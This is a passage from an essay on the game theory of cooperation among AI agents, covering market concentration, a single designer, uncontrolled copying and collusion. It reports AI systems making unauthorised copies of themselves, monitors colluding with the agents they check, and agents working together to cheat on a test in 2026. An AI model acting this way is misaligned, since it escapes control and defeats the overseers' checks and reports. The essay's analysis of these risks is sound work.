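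Concentration also makes sudden change possible. Hammond and colleagues list uniformity among agents, and the correlated failures it causes, as a risk in networks of AIs. If a firm with 60% of the market releases an update that makes its tit-for-tat agents forgive every defection, unconditional cooperators rise from zero to 60% of the population in a day, which is enough for rare defectors to profit. Drift might take tens of thousands of generations to produce the same change. The firm can reverse the update just as quickly if it notices the mistake in time.

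### A single designer

Extreme concentration could remove the evolutionary objection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that humanity might need one to stop evolution from producing outcomes nobody wants.

A sole designer of AI agents could block unapproved variants from running or stop more profitable agents from spreading. It could even use the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because updating every agent at once would keep old and new versions from meeting.

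The drawback is that everyone depends on one designer. If its agents have a flaw, there are no independently built agents to reveal the flaw or replace them. A designer that can make every agent cooperate can also make them all serve it against everyone else.

The absence of rivals would not guarantee stability either. Hall tentatively suggested that selection stops working on the moral code of a dominant culture, so that variation accumulates unopposed and eventually undermines it, as in Rome and dynastic China. A designer without competitors would have to use inspection to find the faults that competition might otherwise expose. Independent marketplaces that each screened their own agents would concentrate less power, but each would have to resist the temptation to attract customers by letting in more aggressive agents.

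### Copying that nobody controls

At the opposite extreme, AIs could reproduce without anyone's permission. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral" in this way. Müller and colleagues think the danger may be close. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They present this copying as a way uncontrolled evolution could begin, not as a result of evolution.

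They also argue that when some experts predict that society will collapse, regulators should plan for the worst case. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. He does support their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

If designers lost control of how AI systems are copied, they would lose most of their ways to protect cooperation. Nobody could screen new variants, withdraw a bad update or decide who may enter a marketplace. The evolutionary objection would then apply with the fewest qualifications, although the theory would still predict cycles of cooperation and defection rather than permanent defection. Boudry notes that arms races in nature, similarly, rarely end with one side winning for good.

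### Cooperation against outsiders

The prisoner's dilemma includes only the players' payoffs, but their cooperation may harm other people, as it harms customers when firms agree to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues distinguish failures to cooperate from *collusion*, which is cooperation in settings where people want agents to compete.

No strategy in the repeated game is permanently stable, so cartels tend to break down, which benefits their customers. Agents can make cooperation more stable by reading each other's code, signing binding contracts or delegating to a mediator, but they can use the same methods to hold a cartel together.

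Collusion could also defeat safety measures that rely on one AI to check another. If a monitor runs on the same model as the agent it monitors, each might expect the other to reason as it does, and cover for the other. Hammond and colleagues include this kind of collusion among the implications of multi-agent risks for AI safety.

AI agents have already cooperated against the wishes of the people running them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately worked together to cheat on a test in July 2026, and how some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

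Nobody has established why the agents sacrificed their own payoffs. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests that training may have made them agreeable and so easy to persuade, that they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or that developers may have trained them on rewards shared by a team. None of these explanations requires the agents to have evolved by copying whoever earned more. Training can apparently produce self-sacrifice that selection on individual payoffs would remove, but it doesn't ensure that agents will sacrifice for the right group.

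Regulators can use the evolutionary objection against colluders by rewarding defection. Many competition authorities already offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses. Suppose that two colluding agents play the repeated game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75, and that a regulator gives a one-off reward to an agent that defects and reports the other. If they play tit for tat, a reward above 1.25 is enough, because the informer can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and still earn more than by continuing to collude. If they play grim trigger, the reward has to exceed 5 to make up for the permanent loss of cooperation.
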